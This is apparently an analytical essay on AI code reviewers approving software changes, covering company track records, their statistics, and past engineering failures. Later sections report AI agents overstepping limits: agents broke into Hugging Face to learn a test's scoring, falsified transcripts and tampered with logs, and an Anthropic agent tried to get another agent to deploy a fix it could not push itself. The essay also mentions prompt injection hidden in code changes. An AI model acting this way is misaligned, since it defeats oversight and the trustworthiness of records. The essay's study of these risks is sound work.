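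A second human reader is a less certain remedy. Kunar and colleagues found in earlier work that two people who searched the same mammogram missed fewer cancers, whether they worked together or apart. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, and most failed, including having pairs search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The exception was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which helped people find more of the rare targets but also led to more false alarms.

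Planted defects, which testers use to measure recall, can serve the same purpose as those bursts. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on only a tenth of the screens. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 screens without warning the students, and told them afterwards whether a T had been present. Some students got the added screens in one block, half of them with a T, while others got them scattered through the task, all with a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than in a comparison block without added screens, and false alarms stayed rare.

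In later experiments, Becker and colleagues had people look for both Ts and Os and varied how often each appeared on the added screens. People improved most at finding the target that appeared more often there. Eye-tracking showed that they directed their attention to shapes resembling that target but did not inspect more of the screen. The benefit seemed to come from believing that targets were more frequent, not from the feedback alone. A company that plants only textbook bugs may therefore mainly improve its engineers' ability to spot those bugs. To help with rare and serious defects, it would have to plant realistic ones of several kinds, often enough to change what people expect.

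Becker and colleagues also review attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Showing people in real time which parts of the screen they had not yet looked at did not help. The prevalence effect disappeared when researchers asked people to choose the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But this method makes people choose an item even when there is no target, and when they then had to decide whether their choice was a real target, the effect came back. Similarly, asking an engineer to name the riskiest line in every change could direct attention to that line, but the engineer would still have to decide whether to approve the change.

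Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too many AI-written changes, and having a second person check long runs of approvals by one reviewer. They did not test either idea. The finding that people watch more closely when reliability varies offers some indirect support for breaking up the routine. But in Yu and colleagues' data, people who reviewed several agents' work became more approving of most of the agents by a similar amount, so moving a reviewer from one agent's changes to another's may not restore their attention. Rotating reviewers off AI-written code altogether for a while would be a better candidate, provided their replacements know the codebase well enough to notice problems.

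## Records of AI reviewers in use at software companies

If people catch only some of what an AI reviewer misses, a company may question whether people still need to approve every change. Several software companies have stopped requiring human approval for part of their code and have published the results. They justify the decision as much by the weakness of human review as by the quality of the AI.

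### The case for handing over approval

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes the fullest case that mandatory human review of AI-written code gives only the appearance of assurance. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and a change often waits more than a day for useful feedback. When an agent writes hundreds of plausible lines, a human reviewer will struggle to find a subtle error and tends to approve the change because the code looks right and the tests pass. An AI reviewer can read the full files, their history and the tests every time, at any hour. Monperrus concludes that people should step in when the agents are unsure or the change is risky.

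Vercel, which hosts websites, examined how people had been reviewing changes to its largest codebase. It reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that reviewers had approved more than half of the pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage.

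*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 150 developers reviewed code with two planted vulnerabilities. One exposed sensitive data through an error message, and the other protected passwords with an algorithm that attackers can break. Of the 33 developers who received no special instructions, 3% found the first and 21% found the second, so an AI reviewer could do better than they did without being very good.

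But when Braz and colleagues told developers to look for security problems, 46% found the first vulnerability and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist made no significant difference. Much of the weakness therefore came from what the reviewers thought they were supposed to look for, which a company can change with one sentence of instructions. A fair test would compare the AI with people who have been told to look for security problems.

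Company logs are weaker evidence than they look. A careful reviewer has no defects to report in a sound change, so approvals without comments don't show how many defects people miss. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes a similar objection to a 2015 Microsoft paper, which reported that only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect. If reviewers leave 100 comments and 15 are about defects, they may have found every defect in the code or hardly any. Outages are also weak evidence, because if every change needs a person's approval before release, a person will have approved each one that causes an outage, however many other bad changes reviewers stopped. The same would be true of an AI at a company where every change needed the AI's approval.

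Monperrus collects existing evidence and reports no new experiment. Monperrus concedes that a model may silently approve a defect where an unsure person would have spoken up, and that agents from one model family may share blind spots. To address this, Monperrus proposes running several agents, possibly on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change goes through. This works less well the more often the agents miss the same defects.

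### 671 changes that skipped review

Vercel has published one of the more detailed records. One of Google's Gemini models reads each change with its title and description and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk and always need human review. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off. Two fixed rules override the model: a change to 100 or more files is high risk, and any change to certain protected files needs human review.

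Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the classifier only labelled changes, and engineers spent about three weeks adjusting its prompt until the labels were accurate enough. In the second, an agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, the agent approved low-risk changes itself, though authors could still ask for a human review. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate (the share of merged changes that engineers later undo) passed 5.1%, three times its usual level, if rollbacks of whole deployments passed 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the experiment.

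Engineers merged 671 of their own low-risk changes without human review and reverted none of them. They reverted two (0.39%) of another 513 low-risk changes that a human had reviewed. The average time to merge a change in the codebase fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

For 671 clean changes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.45%. Vercel reports a slightly more cautious 0.6%, the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval. Both figures are below Vercel's safety limit of 1%.

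The comparison with reviewed changes shows much less. If the unreviewed changes had a true revert rate of 0.39%, the chance of seeing no reverts would be

$$(1-0.0039)^{671} \approx 0.07$$

so a clean run would happen about 7% of the time without any advantage over reviewed changes. Alternatively, suppose the two reverts were equally likely to fall on any of the 1,184 low-risk changes. Both would fall in the reviewed group 19% of the time. With so few reverts, the data also can't exclude, at 95% confidence, that skipping review makes a revert 2.6 times as likely. Vercel writes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but this experiment could have measured only a large one.

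Vercel also did not assign changes to the two groups at random. The 513 reviewed changes are 43% of the low-risk total, the same share that Vercel says received voluntary reviews. If developers asked for a review when they felt unsure, the reviewed group would contain more doubtful changes, and its revert rate could be higher even if review helped. And 70% of the voluntary reviews produced no comments, so the experiment partly compares no review with approval without comment.

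Reverts are also only a proxy for harm. An engineer may fix a broken link with another change instead of reverting the first one, and a security hole that nobody notices leads to neither a fix nor a revert. The company doesn't say how long it watched each change after merging it.

The stopping rule was loose for low-risk changes. Vercel based the limit on the usual revert rate of 1.7%, several times the rate it found for such changes. If the limit applied to the unreviewed changes, engineers could have reverted 34 of the 671 without ending the experiment. That revert rate would have been 13 times the rate among the reviewed changes.

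The classifier sorts changes by type and doesn't check whether the code is correct. The 671 clean merges show that engineers rarely revert low-risk changes to this codebase, but they are almost no evidence of whether an AI can find defects. The important figure for serious harm is how often the classifier labels a dangerous change as low risk. Vercel reports that it flags 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. The remaining 8% and 7% can merge without review unless one of the fixed rules catches them. Many of these may be harmless, but Vercel doesn't say how many.

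Vercel also considered attackers who hide instructions in a change to fool the classifier. It says the worst outcome would be that one low-risk change gets approved. That seems wrong, because an attacker would use the trick to get a dangerous change labeled low-risk. Vercel does limit the danger by never automatically approving changes from first-time contributors and other untrusted authors.

One rollback during the experiment involved an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, and a person then reviewed and approved it. The case counts in the classifier's favour, but it also shows that human review doesn't guarantee a change is safe. It doesn't show that an AI reviewer would have found the fault, because the classifier had only recognised a type of change that needs care.

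The best argument for Vercel's policy may be its effect on the changes that people still review. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk changes on which they raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The company credits the lighter workload. The warning that its agent posted on every high-risk change may have done as much, given how strongly a simple instruction affected the developers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. Either way, people probably checked the risky changes better than before. (They still approved about 12% of them with hardly any review, the same as before the experiment.)

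### Shorter records at Intercom, Customer.io and Rewind

At Intercom, AI approves more than 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. Separate agents check different aspects of a change, such as whether it matches its description, whether its logic is right and whether it is safe. The system does not approve large changes, so authors have a reason to split their work into smaller pieces.

Intercom began with a pilot in which AI approved just over 100 changes, and engineers reverted none of them. That puts the upper bound on the revert rate at about 3%. Intercom reports a revert rate of 0.53% for its AI-written backend code. At that rate, 100 approvals would have a 59% chance of producing no reverts. In the first four weeks of wider use, AI alone approved another 497 changes written by Claude. Intercom doesn't give a separate revert count for those.

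Its most striking figures are the revert rates for AI-written and human-written code:

| Code | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Backend | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend | 0.22% | 2.00% |

Intercom presents this as evidence for its automated review, but the table compares authors, not reviewers. Agents drive more than 93% of the company's pull requests, and AI approves about 19% without a person. If those shares apply to the period in the table, people approved roughly four-fifths of the agent-driven changes, and the low revert rate would mostly describe changes written by AI and reviewed by people.

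AI agents and people may also write different kinds of changes. Suppose that engineers revert 0.2% of easy changes and 8% of hard ones, whoever writes them. If 4.2% of AI-written changes and 66.5% of human-written changes were hard, the backend revert rates would be 0.53% and 5.39%, matching the reported rates. Such a large difference in difficulty would be extreme, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But when agents write nearly everything, the few changes that people still write are likely to be unusual.

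Intercom also reports that downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. It made many other changes in those nine months, so AI approval can't explain the whole drop. By contrast, Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers at other companies from Faros AI, a vendor of engineering measurements. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as their teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Neither figure isolates the effect of letting AI approve code.

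Customer.io, which makes software for sending messages to customers, counts production incidents instead of reverts. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that more than 500 AI approvals over three months led to no incidents. The AI now approves over 60% of pull requests, and the median time to merge them fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. It sends to human reviewers anything above its complexity limits, including architectural changes and infrastructure work.

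The upper bound on the incident rate is 0.6%. An engineer may revert a change over any annoying mistake, but an incident requires a failure that somebody notices in production, so 500 approvals without an incident are weaker evidence of correct code than 500 without a revert. In an example from Bates, a developer wanted to send a user's activity count to an outside service, but the data object also contained the user's name and email address. The code passed its tests, but the AI followed the data through the program, recognised the leak and sent the change to a person. If the AI had missed it, the service would have stored the personal data without any visible failure, and the record might still show no incidents.

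Rewind, which backs up companies' data, had an even shorter record. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, June 2026) reports on one trial week in which an AI reviewer's verdicts had no effect and one week in which its approvals counted. The reviewer approved about 40% of changes, with no known reverts or incidents. At about 40 pull requests a day, that is perhaps 200 approvals, half of them from the trial week. North acknowledges that many were for one-line updates to the version number of an internal library, which engineers had already tested elsewhere.

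People who also reviewed changes that Rewind's AI had approved agreed with the approval about 99% of the time. The company had required 90% agreement before letting the AI's approvals count. If people would have approved nearly all these changes, an AI that approved everything would also score close to 99%. To learn more from agreement, a company would need to include changes that people ought to reject.

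| Company | AI approvals or unreviewed merges | Known failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 671 | no reverts | 0.45% |
| Intercom, pilot | just over 100 | no reverts | about 3% |
| Customer.io | just over 500 | no incidents | 0.6% |
| Rewind | perhaps 200 | no reverts or incidents | about 1.5% |

All four bounds assume independent failures and cover only the kind of failure that the company counted.

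### Meta's larger record

Meta has let AI approve far more changes than these companies have. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

RADAR filters changes in several steps. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, and a statistical model scores how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer then reads the code. It approves only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests. Changes made by fixed scripts can skip the AI review. When an AI agent wrote the change, RADAR waits before merging so that a person can object.

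The risk score alone could produce much of the difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest tenth of changes, by this score, contains 60% of those that cause incidents, so a change in that tenth is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one in the rest. Even if nobody reviewed any of Meta's changes, the low-scoring group would have far fewer incidents per change. The ratio of 1 to 50 therefore describes the whole filter, and the AI reviewer's contribution to it is unknown.

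The way the changes were counted may also make RADAR look better than it is. The rates are fractions of all the changes RADAR reviewed, but it merged only 62% of them. If the other 38% never merged, and the comparison group contains only merged changes, engineers reverted RADAR's merged changes about half as often as those in the comparison group, rather than a third as often.

During the rollout, Meta raised the limit for some changes from the safest 25% by risk score to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say this didn't harm safety, but they report only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether failures rose after the limit changed. They also don't give the number of incidents. Experts examined each incident, and a footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

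RADAR also uses clean records to decide which automated work may skip human review. Meta's AI agent makes many routine changes by following runbooks, each a set of prewritten instructions for one type of task. A runbook becomes eligible if its changes caused no incidents over the previous 60 days and engineers seldom reverted or rejected them. Ten changes a day would total 600 over 60 days, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the incident rate. At 2,000 a day, the highest limit Meta allows, the bound would be 0.0025%. But changes that follow the same instructions are likely to share the same mistakes, so the real evidence is weaker. A runbook can also become eligible before harm that takes longer than 60 days has appeared.

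Meta judges each runbook separately, which is better than giving all AI-written changes one score. A good record on a runbook that removes unused code doesn't count toward one that rewrites database queries. A runbook can also lose its eligibility after an incident, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that cause one.

### Reviewers that prefer to stay silent

OpenAI's case for its code reviewer, published in December 2025, does not propose replacing people with it. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and want engineers to treat the reviewer as one layer of defence. They tuned it for precision, accepting somewhat lower recall, and it comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's cloud coding agent writes on its own. If the absence of a comment counted as approval, the other 64% would pass, including any with a possible problem that the reviewer detected but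 did not report.

A company can reduce this problem by changing the reviewer's instructions. Trębacz and colleagues found that they could steer the reviewer anywhere from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. A reviewer that approves code on its own should probably report more findings than one that comments for busy engineers, with uncertain findings going to a person. A record gathered while the reviewer reported only the most critical and certain problems wouldn't show how well it works when it reports more.

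Ona, which sells AI review tools, found that people accepted 88% of its AI reviewer's comments. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) gives this as the reason for asking whether the AI could approve some changes outright. The acceptance rate doesn't justify that step, because a reviewer can be right almost every time it objects and still miss most defects. Ona did set strict criteria for low-risk changes, and a person still has to merge each one. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. Stark reports no revert or incident rates, so the results show only that approval became faster.

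Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that covered 48,095 proposed changes in 30 days. Its rules favour approval, and a single warning doesn't block a change. Engineers can override the reviewer to force an approval, and they did so in 0.6% of cases, which Cloudflare presents as its proudest figure. The low rate suggests that the reviewer rarely blocked people unreasonably. It doesn't measure how often the reviewer approved bad changes, because a change that was already approved didn't need an override. Cloudflare says that the reviewer doesn't replace human review, because it struggles with effects on other systems and with bugs that depend on precise timing.

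Recent tests suggest that an AI reviewer's approval may prove little about a difficult change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework, to three Claude 5.5 models at three levels of effort. Every patch had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Higher effort helped, but even the best combination of model and effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

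Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews, or 59%, and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315, or 9%. Shen and colleagues calculate that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. With these rates, the chance that an approved patch is wrong is

$$\frac{0.167\times 0.59}{0.167\times 0.59+0.833\times 0.91}\approx 11\%$$

An approval therefore lowers the chance that a patch is wrong only from about 17% to 11%. These figures may understate the models' accuracy, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not require what the failing test checks. The ordinary tests had also removed the easiest mistakes, but the same happens at any company that already runs good tests, where an AI reviewer matters most for the defects those tests miss.

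### Anthropic's approval process

Anthropic's process is better designed than most of the others to find what its AI reviewers miss. Besides using the risk tiers, shadow mode and sampled audits described in the first section, its security staff try to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers, as Clinton reported in August 2026. These checks can reveal a bad approval before it causes an incident, while a company that counts only reverts and incidents finds out after the harm has happened.

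But Clinton gives no results from the audits or the attempted attacks. Without knowing how many approvals were audited and how many of those were wrong, outsiders can judge the process but not the reviewer. The published numbers mainly concern what the reviewers find. After Anthropic began requiring the agents to write a proof of each finding, the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% as the company gained confidence in the findings. Requiring proof should raise precision, but an agent that suspects a real problem and can't prove it may then say nothing, and its silence would be ambiguous in the same way as silence from OpenAI's reviewer.

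Research supports only a weaker version of Clinton's claim that the company's specialised review agents do not share blind spots. Specialisation helps, but agents built on one model still tend to find the same things. In a case study, Song found that giving one model different perspectives, such as a software architect's, produced partly different findings, and that using different models reduced the overlap further.

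Yang and colleagues found that using several agents instead of a single reviewer improved bug detection by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. Telling a single reviewer to explore the code more thoroughly improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by only a tenth. If two reviewers each found 60% of bugs and their misses were independent, together they would find 84%. The much smaller gain in practice suggests that the agents missed many of the same bugs, although the benchmark's limit on the number of comments it scored may have reduced the gain.

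Unlike the agents in the benchmark, Anthropic's each have a narrow task and can look up past incidents, so they may be less likely to miss the same defects. Anthropic could test this by counting how often all of its agents miss the same planted defect. Until it publishes such a test, several approvals from agents on one model deserve less weight than the same number of independent approvals. Adding more models doesn't fully solve the problem. In Song's main experiment, a third model raised the share of planted errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

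The companies' reports also share evidence. Clinton cites Intercom's approvals and its fall in downtime as support for Anthropic's approach, and North cites Intercom's revert rates in explaining Rewind's. A reader of all three could easily count the same evidence three times.

### AI reviewing AI on public GitHub

Outside these companies, AI systems already review a great deal of AI-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They found 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents. An AI had reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%), and in 208,145 of those (84%), the same product had written and reviewed the code. That product was GitHub's Copilot in 166,442 cases.

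The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to about 82,000 in the third. The same product reviewed 96% of Copilot's AI-reviewed pull requests but only 0.5% of Claude Code's. The pairing of author and reviewer may therefore depend more on which tools are bundled than on anyone's judgment about blind spots.

The dataset can't show whether those blind spots exist, because one product may run several models and two products may share a model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also have no list of real defects in the code, and they didn't record human reviews. Three of the four products they could test left 58% to 65% more comments on average on their own pull requests than on those of other products. This is some evidence that AI reviewers don't just approve their own work without checking it. But a few pull requests with many comments produced most of the gap, and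 the pull requests in the two groups may have differed in size and difficulty.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* examines repositories with both human-written and AI-written pull requests. It finds that, of the AI-written pull requests that received reviews, 58% were reviewed only by AI and 8% only by people.

A review under a person's name may come from an AI. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where pull requests needed approval from an account other than the author's. The lead's account approved 88 of the engineers' pull requests, and AI sessions submitted all 88 approvals. Agents also contributed to the engineers' own approvals, and at least one engineer reported checking the agents' findings. If other companies work this way, their comparisons between human-reviewed and AI-reviewed changes may count some AI reviews as human.

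The startup's log also didn't show when an approval was conditional. An engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A count of approvals would include both without showing that the reviewer had found a problem.

### Routine changes and rare, severe harm

For routine changes, records like these can justify dropping human review. Suppose that reading a change takes 15 minutes and the reader catches 21% of defects, as the uninstructed developers did with the easier vulnerability. By the previous section's test, at Vercel's upper bound of 0.45%, reading saves time only if the average missed defect takes more than about 265 hours to deal with. If the reader catches 61%, the threshold is about 90 hours.

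Hardly any mistake in styling or documentation does that much damage. If only a fifth of harmful defects lead to a revert, the upper bound would be five times as high, but the less attentive reader would still need to prevent about 50 hours of damage per defect. Vercel's policy therefore looks reasonable for the changes it was meant for, although its comparison with human review proves little.

The answer changes when a defect could do severe harm. Suppose a defect would expose customer data and create 100,000 hours of work. The same 15 minutes of reading, with the same 21% chance of catching the defect, would be worthwhile if more than one approved change in 84,000 contained such a defect. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, a company would need about 252,000 approvals without such a defect, and some way of discovering any that occurred.

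Vercel, Customer.io and Intercom's pilot together provide about 1,270 changes. If one change in 10,000 contained such a defect, there would be an 88% chance of finding none in that many changes, even though that rate is more than eight times the rate at which reading becomes worthwhile. Meta has enough volume, but its study gives ratios instead of incident counts and includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Several of these companies also rely on undoing changes quickly, which helps less with a leak than with a broken page because reverting the code doesn't bring the data back.

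Evidence is mixed on whether AI reviewers help find severe defects. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers detected severe bugs more easily than minor ones. They also cite an experiment in which experts who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones. Neither result covers deliberately hidden defects.

The low revert rate at these companies depends heavily on keeping dangerous changes away from automatic approval. A company worried about severe harm should therefore test how often its classifier labels a dangerous change low-risk. It would learn more about this from a few hundred realistic dangerous changes, mixed in with ordinary ones, than from approving thousands more styling changes.

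## Failures that followed a clean record

The low revert rates at Vercel, Intercom and Meta come from certain kinds of change, in certain codebases, over weeks or months. Engineers relied on clean records long before AI reviewers existed, and some of those records ended in failures that investigators traced to a mistaken assumption.

### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, traced the loss to software that had never failed in this way on Ariane 4.

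The software ran in a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned this unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

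The routine calculated a number that depended on horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. After about 37 seconds the number exceeded this limit, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The main computer then interpreted the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

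The backup unit, which had the same hardware and software, had failed about 0.05 seconds earlier. Its designers had meant it to protect against random hardware faults, which seldom affect two units at once, but it gave no protection against a design error that both units contained. Likewise, a second run of the same AI reviewer does not protect against flaws that both runs share.

The engineers had wrongly assumed that the backup would fail separately and that the new flight would be enough like the old ones. More Ariane 4 flights could not have corrected them, because the number could not reach the limit on that rocket's path.

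The good record also led to less testing. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software substitutes, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. Lions saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated them. After the accident, investigators ran the software with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

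Engineers had looked for this kind of error before the flight and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected only four, to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight-path data. The inquiry recommended that future reviewers examine the substance of such arguments instead of checking that somebody has done the verification. An AI reviewer that approves a change because its tests pass is checking that the verification was done, not examining the argument behind it.

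### CrowdStrike's validator

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers new rules for detecting attacks, and their computers crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a file of definitions listed 21 input fields for this type of rule, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. One of the new rules was the first to use field 21, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

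The company had released rules of this type before without trouble. Its preliminary review, reproduced by Publicnow (2024), lists a stress test and a first release on 5 March, then three more releases in April. According to the review, as quoted in Intelligent Tech Channels, the company released the July rules because of the earlier testing, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" (an automated program that checks new rules), and the previous successful releases.

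Four clean releases are very little evidence. Even if they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 53%. But none of the four tested the faulty field, because each accepted any value there and so the program never read it. More releases like those four would not have exposed the error. The twelve automated test cases had the same gap.

The validator approved the July rules because it checked them against the definitions file, which wrongly listed 21 fields. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the rules with a tool that took its fields from the same file. The author and the validator therefore relied on the same mistake, although one was a person and the other a simple program. CrowdStrike had assumed that the validator's approval was separate evidence that a rule would work. An AI reviewer that compares code only with the author's description of it can fail in the same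 way.

CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release, not just the first of each type. It also sends new rules to a small group of computers first, which limits the damage from errors the checks miss.

### Microsoft's July fix

On 12 November 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers lost access to their email and other services. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, going by the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The cause was a fix Microsoft had made in July to the servers that direct its network traffic. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the company's preliminary report: "For more than three months, the change was deployed worldwide without impact."

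The fix contained a defect that made processes on a busy server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Constantin explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) that the update had passed load tests on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The defect was worse on machines with more cores, so the weaker machines were an easier test. The simulated traffic also did not match real conditions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026).

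Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, then moved to the affected servers while some capacity was out of service and North American use was at its daily peak. When servers failed, their traffic went to others with the same defect, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination of conditions as within normal operating limits.

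Microsoft had wrongly assumed that three months of use had covered the normal range of conditions. This is an easy mistake to make. Suppose, for illustration, that capacity is reduced on one day in 20 and Teams traffic shifts on one day in 50. If these events are independent, they coincide about once in 1,000 days, so there is a 90% chance that they won't coincide in 100 days. A company with 1,000 servers could then report 100,000 failure-free server-days without having tested the combination once.

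The long delay also made the defect harder to undo. Several companies that let AI approve changes count on reversing mistakes quickly, but Microsoft's usual tools could not do this for a change made months earlier, so its engineers had to write a new update. Under Meta's rule for automated work, which covers the previous 60 days, the July fix would have counted as a success.

Nothing links the outage to AI, and Microsoft's defect got through a conventional process. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, warns against merging AI-written code that nobody has read properly, but concedes that no outage that November can be blamed on such code.

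### Copies of one model that failed together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days on the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

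Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes but communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Some 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their apparent motive was to learn how the test was scored.

This failure contradicted the assumption that agents in separate sandboxes would act independently. If each agent had decided independently, with a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. The agents may have acted alike because they had similar training, or because the message board let one agent's plan spread to the others. Better isolation would prevent plans from spreading, but agents with similar training could still act alike.

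Counting uneventful agent runs as separate trials overstates the evidence if their outcomes are positively correlated. Nobody has published a correlation for these agents, but if it were 0.5 between any two runs, 1,200 clean runs would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

About 500 of the agents did not join. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings, a commenter quotes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. A monitor built on the same model might therefore object sometimes, though one incident can't show how often.

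According to noze, the investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined had been falsified, and Greenblatt writes that agents tried to tamper with logs. A track record compiled from such files would be wrong even with careful statistics. Companies should keep the record of an AI reviewer's decisions where neither the reviewer nor the agents it checks can edit it.

### An agent that changed after an upgrade

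At Anthropic, an AI agent investigates alerts about software in use. It could read logs, write documents and post messages in company channels, but it could not deploy a fix. Clinton reports that after the company upgraded its model, the agent, on its own initiative, messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. The request reached a human review gate, which stopped it.

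After an upgrade, a reviewer's earlier record no longer counts as statistical evidence about it, as the discussion of correlated failures explained, and this case shows one way that can happen. The agent's permissions had apparently left this route open before the upgrade, so if the older model had a clean record, that was because it had not tried the route. Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on a model's instructions or on beliefs about what it can do.

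The gate worked because it did not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. A company that removed the gate because it had never stopped anything would have lost it just before it was needed.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Each of these accounts exists because something went wrong. Nobody sets up an inquiry when a manufacturer moves old software to a new rocket and it works. If three such reuses fail, the three reports will read much the same whether there were 100 reuses in all or 100,000. The cases disprove the claim that a long clean record is enough by itself, but they can't show how often failures follow such records.

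Investigators also know the outcome when they start, which makes the error look more obvious than it was. Lions notes that reviewers on the Ariane 5 programme had dealt successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures. First explanations can also change. Microsoft attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before in its preliminary report, and to planned maintenance in its final report.

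Companies also have an interest in how these failures are described. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Anthropic wrote about their own. METR's investigators came from outside OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact their report. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To calculate a failure rate from the log, a company would also have to count the runs without incidents and look for incidents that had gone unnoticed.

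### When the work differs from the record

Ariane 5, CrowdStrike and Microsoft all met conditions that were missing from their records. A reviewer's overall failure rate is an average over the kinds of work it receives:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the work of kind *i*, and $p_i$ is the failure rate on that kind. A clean record bounds *p* only for the mix of work that produced it.

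An AI reviewer with 10,000 clean reviews, ten of them of login code, has an upper bound of 0.03% on its overall failure rate but 26% on its failure rate for login code. If a company moves it to a codebase where half of the changes involve logins, its record is consistent with failures on about 13% of the work. For a kind of work it has never reviewed, the bound is 100%.

That last figure is too pessimistic if there is good reason to think the new work resembles the old. A reviewer that reads one Python project well can probably read another. But this argument depends on how the reviewer works, and the number of clean reviews doesn't strengthen it. Ariane's engineers also had an argument for leaving the variable unprotected. Lions recommended finding the hidden assumptions that flight software makes about its inputs and checking each against the equipment's limits. Nobody can yet list a trained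 model's assumptions that way, so users of an AI reviewer have to find its limits mainly by testing.

### Reviewers that respond to being observed

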